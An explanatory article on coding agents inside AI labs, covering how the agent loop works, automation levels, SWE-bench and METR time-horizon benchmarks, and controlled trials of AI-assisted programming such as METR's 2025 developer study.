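# Coding agents and the automation of software engineering within AI labs

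## What coding agents are and what work an AI lab does

A coding agent is a program that lets a language model do software work. The model reads and edits files, runs commands, sees the results and continues until the task is done. Two of the best known are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Both companies are AI labs, meaning they develop their own large AI models. They sell their agents to outside programmers, and their own staff use them to build the next generation of models.

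AI labs' in-house use of coding agents has drawn attention because an AI system that speeds up AI development helps to produce a better system, which may speed up development further. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term for the full form, in which a system can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that nobody at the company has seen such a system yet. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, traces the idea to the computer scientist I. J. Good, who wrote in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion". According to CSET, some observers see the early stages of Good's feedback loop in present-day tools, while others see fairly mundane software used in work that people still direct.

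### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own it can't open a file. An agent is a model plus an ordinary program around it, which programmers call a harness, and the work goes back and forth between them:

1. A person types an instruction. The harness passes it to the model along with a description of the available tools, such as one that reads a file and one that runs a command.
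2. The model produces output. This may contain some reasoning in plain language, and it usually contains a tool call, a short piece of text in a fixed format that names a tool and gives its settings.
3. The harness carries out the call on a real machine.
4. The harness adds the result (the file's contents, the command's printout, an error message) to the text so far and hands all of it back to the model.
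5. The model produces its next output in light of that result. The cycle repeats until the output contains no tool call, only a message to the person.

Agents differ from chatbots mostly in step 4. If a chatbot suggests a command that fails, it gets no sign of the failure unless the user reports it. An agent gets the error message and can try something else. *How agents are transforming work* (OpenAI, 2026) draws a similar contrast, saying that chatbot exchanges tend to be short and self-contained, while agents can run for minutes or hours, calling tools and iterating towards a solution.

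In a hypothetical example, a lab is training a model on several hundred graphics chips when the run fails overnight. An engineer tells the agent that the run stopped at step 41,200 and asks why. The agent's first tool call prints the end of the log, which shows that one chip halted on a failed check but doesn't identify the check. Its next call repeats that step on an ordinary processor, where error messages are more precise. Models handle text as numbered pieces called tokens, and this model's tokens are numbered from 0 to 128,255. The new error message shows that the model received token number 128,256, so something in the training data is off by one.

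The agent searches the code to learn which data file the run was reading at that moment, then writes a twenty-line script that finds 312 documents in the file with the bad number. A wider scan finds two more files with the same fault, and all three date from the day after a colleague added a token to the program that does the numbering. That change is a plausible but untested cause, so the agent trains a tiny copy of the model for ten steps on the bad file, and the copy crashes. When the agent rebuilds the file with the old numbering, the copy trains normally. The agent then adds a safeguard that rejects any file with an out-of-range number and runs the project's tests. One test fails because the safeguard can't handle empty files, so the agent fixes the safeguard. The engineer has typed only two sentences by the time the agent explains the cause and asks whether to rebuild the other two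 files and restart the run from the last saved copy.

Real incidents can go much the same way. In one that Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began crashing training jobs, and Anthropic's model Claude tested one environment setting at a time until it isolated the debugging flag responsible.

Everything in the loop has to pass through the model's context window, the largest amount of text the model can take in at once. Windows are large, but a training log can run to millions of lines, and every tool result takes up room. An agent can save space by searching a log for errors instead of reading it whole, and by keeping notes in a file to reread later. When the window is nearly full, a harness will typically have the model summarise the work so far and continue from the summary, without whatever the summary left out. If it left out that a data file was already repaired, the agent may repair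 the file again or base its next step on a wrong assumption about the file's contents.

Another way around the limit is to use subagents. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of a task, and it has its own window. In the invented case, a subagent could scan four thousand data files and return only the names of the three bad ones, so the main agent would never have to hold the rest. Several subagents can work at once. A person can also keep several sessions open. A session is one continuous piece of work between a person and an agent, from the first request to the last action. OpenAI found that by June 2026, the top 1% of its own daily users regularly used more than 60 hours of agent work in a single day, which requires many agents working in parallel.

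Software also gives agents automated feedback that few other occupations have. A test is a small program that runs another program and checks the result. An agent can write a change, run the tests, read which ones failed and revise, dozens of times, with no person watching. But a change can pass every test and still be wrong in a way nobody thought to check, or so tangled that the next engineer can't build on it. Much of research has no such test. For example, no script can check within a minute whether somebody picked the right experiment to run next.

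People still direct coding agents, to varying degrees. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction.

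### From completing lines to working for hours

Until recently, people in AI labs wrote their code by hand. Anthropic says that in its early days, from 2021 to 2023, it looked like any other technology company, with people typing code and documents on laptops. The first AI coding aid that programmers widely used was code completion, in tools such as GitHub Copilot, which appeared in 2021. The programmer starts a line and the editor suggests the rest, much as a phone suggests the next word. The programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion, and the tool doesn't run any code.

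Chatbots let programmers request larger pieces of code. From 2023 a programmer could describe a function in English, copy the answer from the chat window into an editor, run it, and paste any error back into the chat. The programmer was doing the harness's job of passing text between the model and the computer. Claude Code, which Anthropic launched as a research preview in February 2025, and Codex, which OpenAI released a few months later, automated this transfer.

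Lab staff switched to coding agents at different times. According to OpenAI, its average employee used less than 10% of their tokens in Codex through August 2025 and the rest in ChatGPT. The average engineer there had moved most of their use to Codex by December 2025, and lawyers, recruiters and finance staff followed around April 2026. At Anthropic, Claude's share of the code that staff merged into the shared codebase rose from low single digits before Claude Code to more than 80% in May 2026.

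Most recently, people have begun to leave agents alone for longer. The loop is the same as in early 2025, but the models make mistakes less often, which matters a great deal over a long task. An agent that makes a fatal mistake in one step out of a hundred will finish a 30-step task about 74% of the time, and a 300-step task about 5% of the time. If it makes a fatal mistake in only one step out of a thousand, it will finish the 300-step task about 74% of the time. This calculation is too simple, because real agents notice and undo many of their own errors, but it helps explain why modest gains in reliability can make much longer tasks feasible. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled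 researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### What building a model involves

In outline, the process is short. OpenAI, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gives what it admits is a simplified version: build a large computer, use it to pretrain a model on a large unstructured dataset, then apply other techniques to draw out the abilities that the model has acquired. Three terms recur in any account of this work:

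- Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of data.
- Reinforcement learning has the model attempt tasks, scores the attempts, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.
- Inference is the running of a trained model to produce output, whether for a customer or inside an agent.

Most of the labour goes into the work surrounding these steps. Anthropic divides it into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next), though the two are harder to separate in practice. In 2024 the research institute Epoch AI asked AI researchers about their daily work for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. They described a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result in which hypotheses came quickly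 and implementation took most of the time. Six of eight participants predicted that a substantial fraction of researchers' working hours would be automated if AI could solve, unaided, evaluations built around implementing experiments and debugging. If they are right, a coding agent could change research considerably without producing good research ideas.

OpenAI cautions that an improvement to a model only counts once researchers have designed it, written evaluations to judge it, built the infrastructure to test it at scale, caught the bugs and unsafe behaviour that appear during training, and integrated it into the main training run. A failure at any step can delay the whole process, no matter how fast the other steps have become.

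Measuring how much of this work agents have taken over requires a more detailed list of tasks. Economists who study automation usually use O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 US occupations by their tasks. Its nearest match to a lab researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", whose first listed task is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software. That would cover almost anything an AI engineer does. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho therefore drew up a list for AI development alone, with more than sixty tasks in six categories, in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). They split a task wherever AI might plausibly take over its parts at very different times, and they tried to describe in particular detail the work that calls for research taste, the ability to judge which problems, ideas and results deserve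 further effort.

A single project can pass through all six categories, or phases. Suppose a team suspects that its model loses track of facts in long documents. *Decide* covers choosing whether to put people and computing power into this problem rather than another, and later whether to scale up a promising training recipe. *Design* covers research ideas and engineering specifications, such as a plan to train the model on long documents with questions about their opening pages. *Build* covers writing the experiment code and assembling those documents into a dataset.

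Epoch AI describes the *Run* phase in the most detail. It includes monitoring training runs, catching problems such as the crash at step 41,200, and getting the run working again. It also includes keeping large clusters of chips working and keeping the service that customers use stable. *Analyze* covers interpreting experiments and models, such as working out whether the retrained model has got better at long documents or has only picked up the style of the practice questions. *Communicate* covers sharing findings, feedback, status reports and decisions, for example in a memo that gives the rest of the lab the main takeaways.

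Epoch AI acknowledges that the list could become outdated because it is based on how people work now. AI systems might share results in a way that doesn't require the memo. They might also make progress through methods very different from current research, in which case a list of human tasks would miss what mattered. Counting tasks also ignores how much each one matters. Even if agents took over fifty of the sixty tasks, the other ten might still delay the lab's work.

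### Levels of automation

The tasks came with a scale for how much of each one AI does. Epoch AI numbers the steps from 0 to 5. Anthropic has since adopted the scale for its own reporting, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company labels the steps AL0 to AL5, where AL stands for automation level.

| Level | Epoch AI's name | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
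| AL0 | Not used | Nothing of value | All of the work |
| AL1 | Marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing of text | The work, in the same way as before |
| AL2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drive, and review everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | Large chunks, under close direction | Make the calls and stitch the pieces together |
| AL4 | Leads | Most of the task, end to end, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct course and approve the output |
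| AL5 | Autonomous | The task, end to end | Little or nothing |

The agent that traced the crashed run was working at AL4, because the engineer gave it a high-level request and kept the decision about whether to restart. If the engineer had told it which log to read and which files to scan, it would have been working at AL3. At AL5, the agent might have responded to an automatic alert, repaired the data and restarted the run without waiting for an engineer.

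Definitions of the scale's top level differ slightly. Epoch AI's wording allows for "little or no human involvement", whereas Anthropic, according to Mint, reserves AL5 for work with no human in the loop, from spotting the problem to deploying the solution. A task that needed one quick human approval could therefore reach the top level under the first definition but not the second. Epoch AI used the scale to rate how much of each task its authors thought current AI could automate, and called the ratings quite subjective. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* instead applies the levels to the company's own R&D, to estimate how much of it AI performs in practice.

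AI labs started by automating their own work. In the 2025 opinion piece *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, Daniel Paleka argues that a company serious about winning the AI race has little reason to automate anything but AI R&D, except to raise capital or earn money. The industry is small and can pursue only a few priorities, which Paleka thinks is why coding agents were basically the only competent agents of 2025. Coding is also a practical place to start because code is already on a computer, it can be tested quickly, and the people who build the agents use them all day and see where they fail.

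Several kinds of evidence show how far this has gone, and they measure different things. Benchmarks score models on fixed tasks. Controlled trials compare programmers with and without AI help. The labs count code and agent hours, grade how real tasks turned out, describe individual projects, track defects and incidents, and survey their staff. Most of these figures come from companies that sell coding agents and choose what to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides an outside check on one lab. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to the company, but Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

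## Benchmarks and fixed tests

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule that its makers set before any model attempts them. Every model faces the same tasks, so people can compare models with each other and over time, and outsiders can often run the test without a lab's help. But the range of tasks is narrow. To score thousands of attempts cheaply, the makers mostly pick tasks where a program can tell success from failure, and a program can't do that for a lot of the work in an AI lab.

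### How SWE-bench grades a patch

SWE-bench, a standard test of software engineering, uses real bug reports from open-source projects. The agent gets a report and the project's code from before the bug was fixed, and it has to write a patch (a set of code changes). A grader then applies the patch and runs two sets of tests, both of which must pass. Epoch AI calls them fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The pass-to-pass tests already passed on the old code, and they check that the patch hasn't broken something else.

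Suppose a calendar program skips 29 February. A fail-to-pass test might check that the day after 28 February 2028 is the 29th, while the pass-to-pass tests check dates in other months. A patch that corrects the leap-year rule would get the same score as one that makes an exception only for 2028.

According to Anthropic, models went from scoring in the low single digits on SWE-bench to saturating it in two years. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score close to 100%, and after that it can't show whether a new model is better than the last. Some of the remaining failures may be due to flawed tasks. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of tasks are flawed in SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version that people screened for errors.

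Passing the tests is also easier than getting a patch accepted. METR (2026) paid four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 patches that agents had written for three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, without knowing which patches were written by people and which by models. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so maintainers evidently often disagree about what is ready to merge.

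METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. After the correction, acceptance averaged 24 percentage points below the automated grader's score, compared with 35 points before it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the reported bug.

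The agents had only one attempt each, though, whereas a human contributor would usually read the maintainer's comments and try again. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work, and thinks better prompting would probably have solved many of the problems. The maintainers also worked under unusual conditions, with old bugs and without the project's usual automated checks. Some evidence suggested that acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but it weakened when METR looked only at the models that were the best of their time. All five models are now more than a year old, so the study is better evidence about how to interpret a SWE-bench score than about how today's agents would perform.

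### How METR computes a time horizon

Percentage scores are hard to compare across benchmarks, and they stop rising once models reach the maximum. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025), at METR, proposed measuring difficulty in human working time instead. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

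METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures time horizons. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR plots the agent's success rate against the human time and fits a logistic curve, which falls in an S-shape from near 100% on the shortest tasks towards zero on the longest.

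One way to write the curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where P is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon and k sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, P is one half, whatever the value of k.

METR first estimated the 50% horizon of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 2 hours and 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. If k is assumed to be 1 to keep the arithmetic simple, a 34-minute task has a t/h of about a quarter and a P of 80%, while an eight-hour task has a P of about 22%. The 80% horizon is therefore 34 minutes, a quarter of the 50% horizon. With a flatter curve, where k is 0.6, the 80% horizon would be only about 14 minutes, even with the same 50% horizon. The 99% horizon would be under a minute and a half even on the steeper curve. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks,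 and a few broken ones could spoil the result.

The curve hides large differences between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So for a model with a two-hour horizon, the outcome of some two-hour tasks is close to certain rather than 50-50, and the user may not know in advance which tasks these are.

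The 80% horizon is also read from the fitted curve rather than measured separately. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, h and k, and METR (2026) warns that they can't fit the top and bottom of the data independently. If a new model improves on very long tasks but stays the same on short ones, the fitted curve flattens, and the model's 80% horizon can fall.

The choice of tasks also affects the estimated horizon. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. As a result, the estimated doubling time of the frontier horizon since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

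### From one hour to a working week

METR's estimates for several models on the enlarged collection are below. The first four date from January 2026, before METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, so its current figures for them may differ somewhat.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
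| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The intervals for the last two are so wide because METR was running out of tasks that the models couldn't do. Without failures on the longest tasks, METR has little evidence of where the curve should come down. METR's Joel Becker said that adding or removing a single task could have moved the Opus 4.6 estimate to about eight or 20 hours (quoted in Timothy B. Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR now labels any estimate above 16 hours on that set of tasks as unreliable.

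At 80% reliability the horizons are much shorter. The figure for Opus 4.6 is far below 12 hours, and the writer and investor Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Mythos Preview at about four hours. Someone who wants to hand over a task without checking the result would care more about these numbers, and would probably want reliability above 80%.

Longer tasks would help, but evaluators would also need to measure how long people take to do them. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. It pays people at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks away from their jobs to do one.

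METR published its newest results, which use much longer tasks, on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Hamza Faisal, 2026), which cites reporting by The Information. The 2025 paper had found a doubling time of about seven months. At that rate the horizon grows a little over threefold in a year, compared with about tenfold at the newer rate. Most of the human completion times in the new collection are estimates, so "a working week" is a rough figure.

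Independent analysts are more confident in the growth rate of METR's time horizons than in the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's calculation while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also affect the doubling time.

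*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions the unit of METR's curve, which treats each doubling of human time as the same increase in difficulty for AI. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian found that this is nearly true except between about two and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Extending a time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was under four minutes and Claude Sonnet 3.7's was about an hour, so some of the apparent progress between them may have required little improvement in ability. The same objection doesn't apply to the increase from hours to days.

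### Tests that resemble research

METR's collection includes some research engineering tasks from a benchmark called RE-Bench, and those results feed into the time horizons above. Another benchmark, CORE-Bench, gives an agent the code and data from a published paper, and the agent must get everything running and reproduce the paper's results. Anthropic reports that AI systems managed this about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Reproducing a paper is a common first step in research, and it suits automatic grading because the correct results are already published.

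Anthropic runs its own test, which is closer to everyday lab work. It gives each new Claude model the code for training a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes a fixed set of correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

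The rise from 3x to 52x on an unchanged test is strong evidence that the models improved at this kind of optimisation, but the size of the speedup depends on how slow the code was to begin with. Engineers at a lab have usually spent a long time tuning the code for their largest training runs, so it has far less waste to remove. A 52x speedup there isn't plausible, though even 1.1x could be worth a great deal of money. The test also covers only one step of an experiment, after someone else has decided what to optimise and how to check it.

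A study that Anthropic published in April 2026 gave agents more freedom. The question was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters for safety because people may eventually have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. A method's score was the share it recovered of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance on its own and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If these were 60% and 80% accuracy, for example, a method that reached 70% would have recovered half the gap.

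Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents recovered 97%. The agents proposed ideas, designed every experiment themselves, ran the experiments and shared findings with each other. In the invented example, these results correspond to 64.6% accuracy for the humans and 79.4% for the agents.

The two sides didn't put in equal effort. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, perhaps ten times what two people work in a week, and used about $18,000 of computing power. The difference may hardly matter to a lab, because $18,000 is cheap for a good result and the agents can work in parallel. A more serious problem is that the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic uses in its products. Agents that can test many ideas against one score may settle on methods that suit the particular models and data in the test. People also chose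 the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and finding a research question that can be scored so easily is a good part of the work.

Tests of research judgment are harder to build. For one such test, Anthropic picked 129 moments from real sessions in early 2026 at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64%. Because Anthropic chose moments when people went wrong, these results don't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. They do suggest that newer models are less likely to take the same detours, provided that the judge isn't biased towards suggestions from its own family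 of models.

METR's November update included some judgment tasks with human graders. In one, models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers to use, and the staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR still rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. There are only a few of them, and an expert has to read each answer.

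In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) similarly gave six models real office tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard the institute expects of its employees. The models included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which are among the strongest available to the public, so older models can't explain this result, though they might explain the one in the maintainers' study.

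### How far clean tasks predict lab work

The people who take METR's tests start each task unfamiliar with the code, much like a new hire. Somebody who already knows the code can be much faster, by as much as ten times according to an estimate that Naam cites. A task that METR counts as eight hours might then take 48 minutes for the engineer who wrote the code. An agent with an eight-hour horizon is therefore less useful to that engineer than it sounds.

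The tasks also leave out much of what makes real work difficult. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones: a program can score every task, no other agents interfere, resources are seldom tight, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. In a lab, several teams may want the same chips, and restarting a large training run with a wrong setting can waste days of computing. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole, which is consistent with what the maintainers found.

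Training may widen the gap between how well models do on benchmarks and how well they do at work that is hard to score. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, points out that many of the longer tasks in METR's earlier collection were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning exercises, which labs also train their models to do. Labs have commercial reasons to train on these problems, so the gap could grow even if they aren't trying to do well on METR's chart.

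The benchmarks are still informative. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, although the time horizons differed widely. Reproducing results and speeding up training code are real parts of AI research. A lab can also make some of its work more like a benchmark by writing better tests or giving agents a number to improve. Agents in a lab can ask questions and revise their work after a review, which the maintainers' study didn't allow.

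In November 2026, OpenAI reported that during October its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. GPT-6 Astra's 50% time horizon on METR's tasks is about a working week, meaning it is predicted to complete half of the tasks that would take a person that long. That is at least ten times the length of the OpenAI tasks. The two organisations estimate human time differently, so the comparison is loose, but a tenfold gap is too large to be explained by rounding.

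Forecasts depend on whether the gap between the benchmark and real lab work is stable. If lab work stays a factor of ten behind and the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, lab work is only about a year behind the benchmark. Naam argues that the gap is growing, based on figures from OpenAI and Google for the tasks their agents complete 80% of the time. The benchmark side of that argument is weaker than it looks, because Naam estimates recent models' horizons from a general capability score instead of using METR's measurements. If the gap is growing anyway, the chart would overstate how fast agents are improving at lab work, as well as how long a task they can complete there.

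## Controlled trials of AI-assisted programming

Benchmarks mostly test agents working alone, so they can't show how much time an agent saves the person who uses it. Comparing programmers who use AI with programmers who don't can be misleading, because the two groups may differ in other ways. Those who use AI might be faster programmers anyway, or they might work on newer and simpler projects. Comparing tasks within one person's work has the same problem. If an engineer gives the easy bugs to an agent and fixes the hard ones by hand, the agent will seem to save time even if it saves none.

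A randomised controlled trial avoids this problem by choosing at random which people or tasks get AI, so fast programmers and easy tasks end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers. If the trial is big enough, a clear difference between the groups is probably due to the AI. Usage records can't provide this comparison. Anthropic can count how much of its merged code Claude wrote, but not how much its staff would have written in the same month without Claude.

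Random assignment doesn't make the participants or the tasks typical. A trial on students building a small website can accurately measure how AI assistance affects those students and still poorly predict how it affects engineers at an AI lab.

Trials also measure productivity in different ways. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed the research on coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, of which a typical study used about five. Lines of code and merged changes are easy to count, but AI can raise both without anyone getting more done, for instance by writing wordier code. Task completion time is harder to distort, provided someone defines the task before anyone knows whether AI will help with it.

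### METR's 2025 trial

The best-known trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), took this approach. METR recruited 16 experienced developers at $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards for accepting changes.

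Each developer listed real tasks from the project, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, the developer could choose any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers usually recorded their screens and reported their total working time, including time spent on changes that the project's reviewers requested. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

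With so few tasks, one side can easily get harder ones by chance. METR corrected for this with the developers' own forecasts, using the equation

log T = a + b·AI + d·log F + e

where T is the time the task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the forecast for doing the task without AI, and e is whatever the rest of the equation leaves unexplained. METR estimated a, b and d from the data. The effect of AI on working time is then exp(b) − 1. If b were zero, AI would make no difference.

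METR's estimate of b was about 0.17, which means that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Without the correction for difficulty, the estimated slowdown would have been 34%, because the tasks on which AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder.

The developers had instead forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, and on average they expected savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

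The developers' forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell a long task from a short one. But they misjudged the effect of AI, which is harder to notice because nobody does the same task both with and without it. Some participants also said that working with AI took less effort, and easier work may feel faster. After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. The gap between perceived and measured speed is a good reason to be cautious about lab staff's reports of their own productivity.

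The result also conflicted with six earlier studies listed by Becker and colleagues, all of which found gains, from 21% to 65%. Some of these used short artificial tasks, such as writing a very basic web server, which resembles much of the code in models' training data. Others used real work but measured output, such as lines of code. None combined experienced developers, codebases they knew well and a measure fixed in advance.

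### Why AI slowed the developers down

METR looked into 21 possible explanations. It found some evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear evidence either way on the other ten. Most of these checks split a small set of tasks into smaller groups, so they can suggest causes but not establish them.

Several of the likely causes relate to how well the developers knew their projects. AI slowed them down more on familiar kinds of task. It could help a lot on unfamiliar ones, and one developer who was new to a feature of the version-control program Git thought that AI had saved three hours. The developers also knew things about the code that nobody had written down, such as which odd-looking line had to stay because old data depended on it. The projects were also so large that the AI sometimes edited the wrong parts.

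The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. This fits Claude Sonnet 3.7's 50% time horizon of about an hour. The developers could have avoided the slowdown by not using AI, but they believed it was helping, so METR also counts their optimism as a cause.

METR could largely rule out some less interesting explanations:

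- **Cheating.** Developers used AI on a forbidden task in only three of the 54 recordings that METR checked.
- **An unfamiliar editor.** Developers who used similar editors with and without AI still had a slowdown of 24%.
- **Unfinished tasks.** The slowdown was 21% among developers who finished everything they had committed to.
- **Inaccurate time reports.** Times from the screen recordings gave almost the same slowdown as the developers' own reports.
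- **Outdated models.** Most developers used models that were among the best available at the time.

It was less clear whether practice would have helped. Developers showed no obvious improvement over their first 50 hours with Cursor. Only one was initially known to have more experience, and that developer seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. After METR put the paper online, a second developer, whom AI had slowed down, reported more than 100 hours of earlier experience. Including this developer reduced the apparent benefit among those with more than 50 hours to roughly zero.

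The developers may also have done more on each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast time, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and those who said their tasks had grown were slowed down less than the others.

METR warned against applying the result to other settings or later models, and said that more reliable AI could speed up the same developers on the same projects. Most of the work took place in February and March 2025, when Claude Code had only just appeared. The 19% figure is therefore mostly of historical interest, but developers may well continue to misjudge their own speed when using newer models.

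### When developers won't work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and a wider range of projects. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The trial included 57 developers, ten of them from the original study, and more than 800 tasks in 143 codebases.

| Group | Effect of AI on time taken | Confidence interval |
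|---|---|---|
| Original trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Another way to express these figures is uplift, the ratio of a person's output with AI to their output without it. If a task takes 18% less time, the uplift is 1/0.82, or about 1.2. Both intervals in the follow-up include zero, so the raw data are compatible with AI having made no difference.

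METR thinks the real time savings were probably larger than the trial measured, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that AI helped most. More developers than before declined to take part, since they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

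For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI would save six minutes on eight of them and 54 minutes on the other two, or 26% of the total time. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%. The random assignment is still fair, and the result is correct for the eight tasks that remain.

Some developers also skipped tasks after the coin flip assigned them to work without AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. Other flaws could bias the result in either direction. Some participants said the quality of their work differed between conditions, and finishing a task faster isn't a clear gain if the code is worse.

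Agents also made it harder to say how long a task took. Suppose a programmer spends 10 minutes briefing an agent, does something else for 50 minutes while the agent runs, and then checks the result for 20 minutes. The task took 80 minutes by the clock and 30 minutes of the programmer's attention. If it would have taken an hour by hand, the agent either added a third to the time or halved it, depending on which number the programmer reports.

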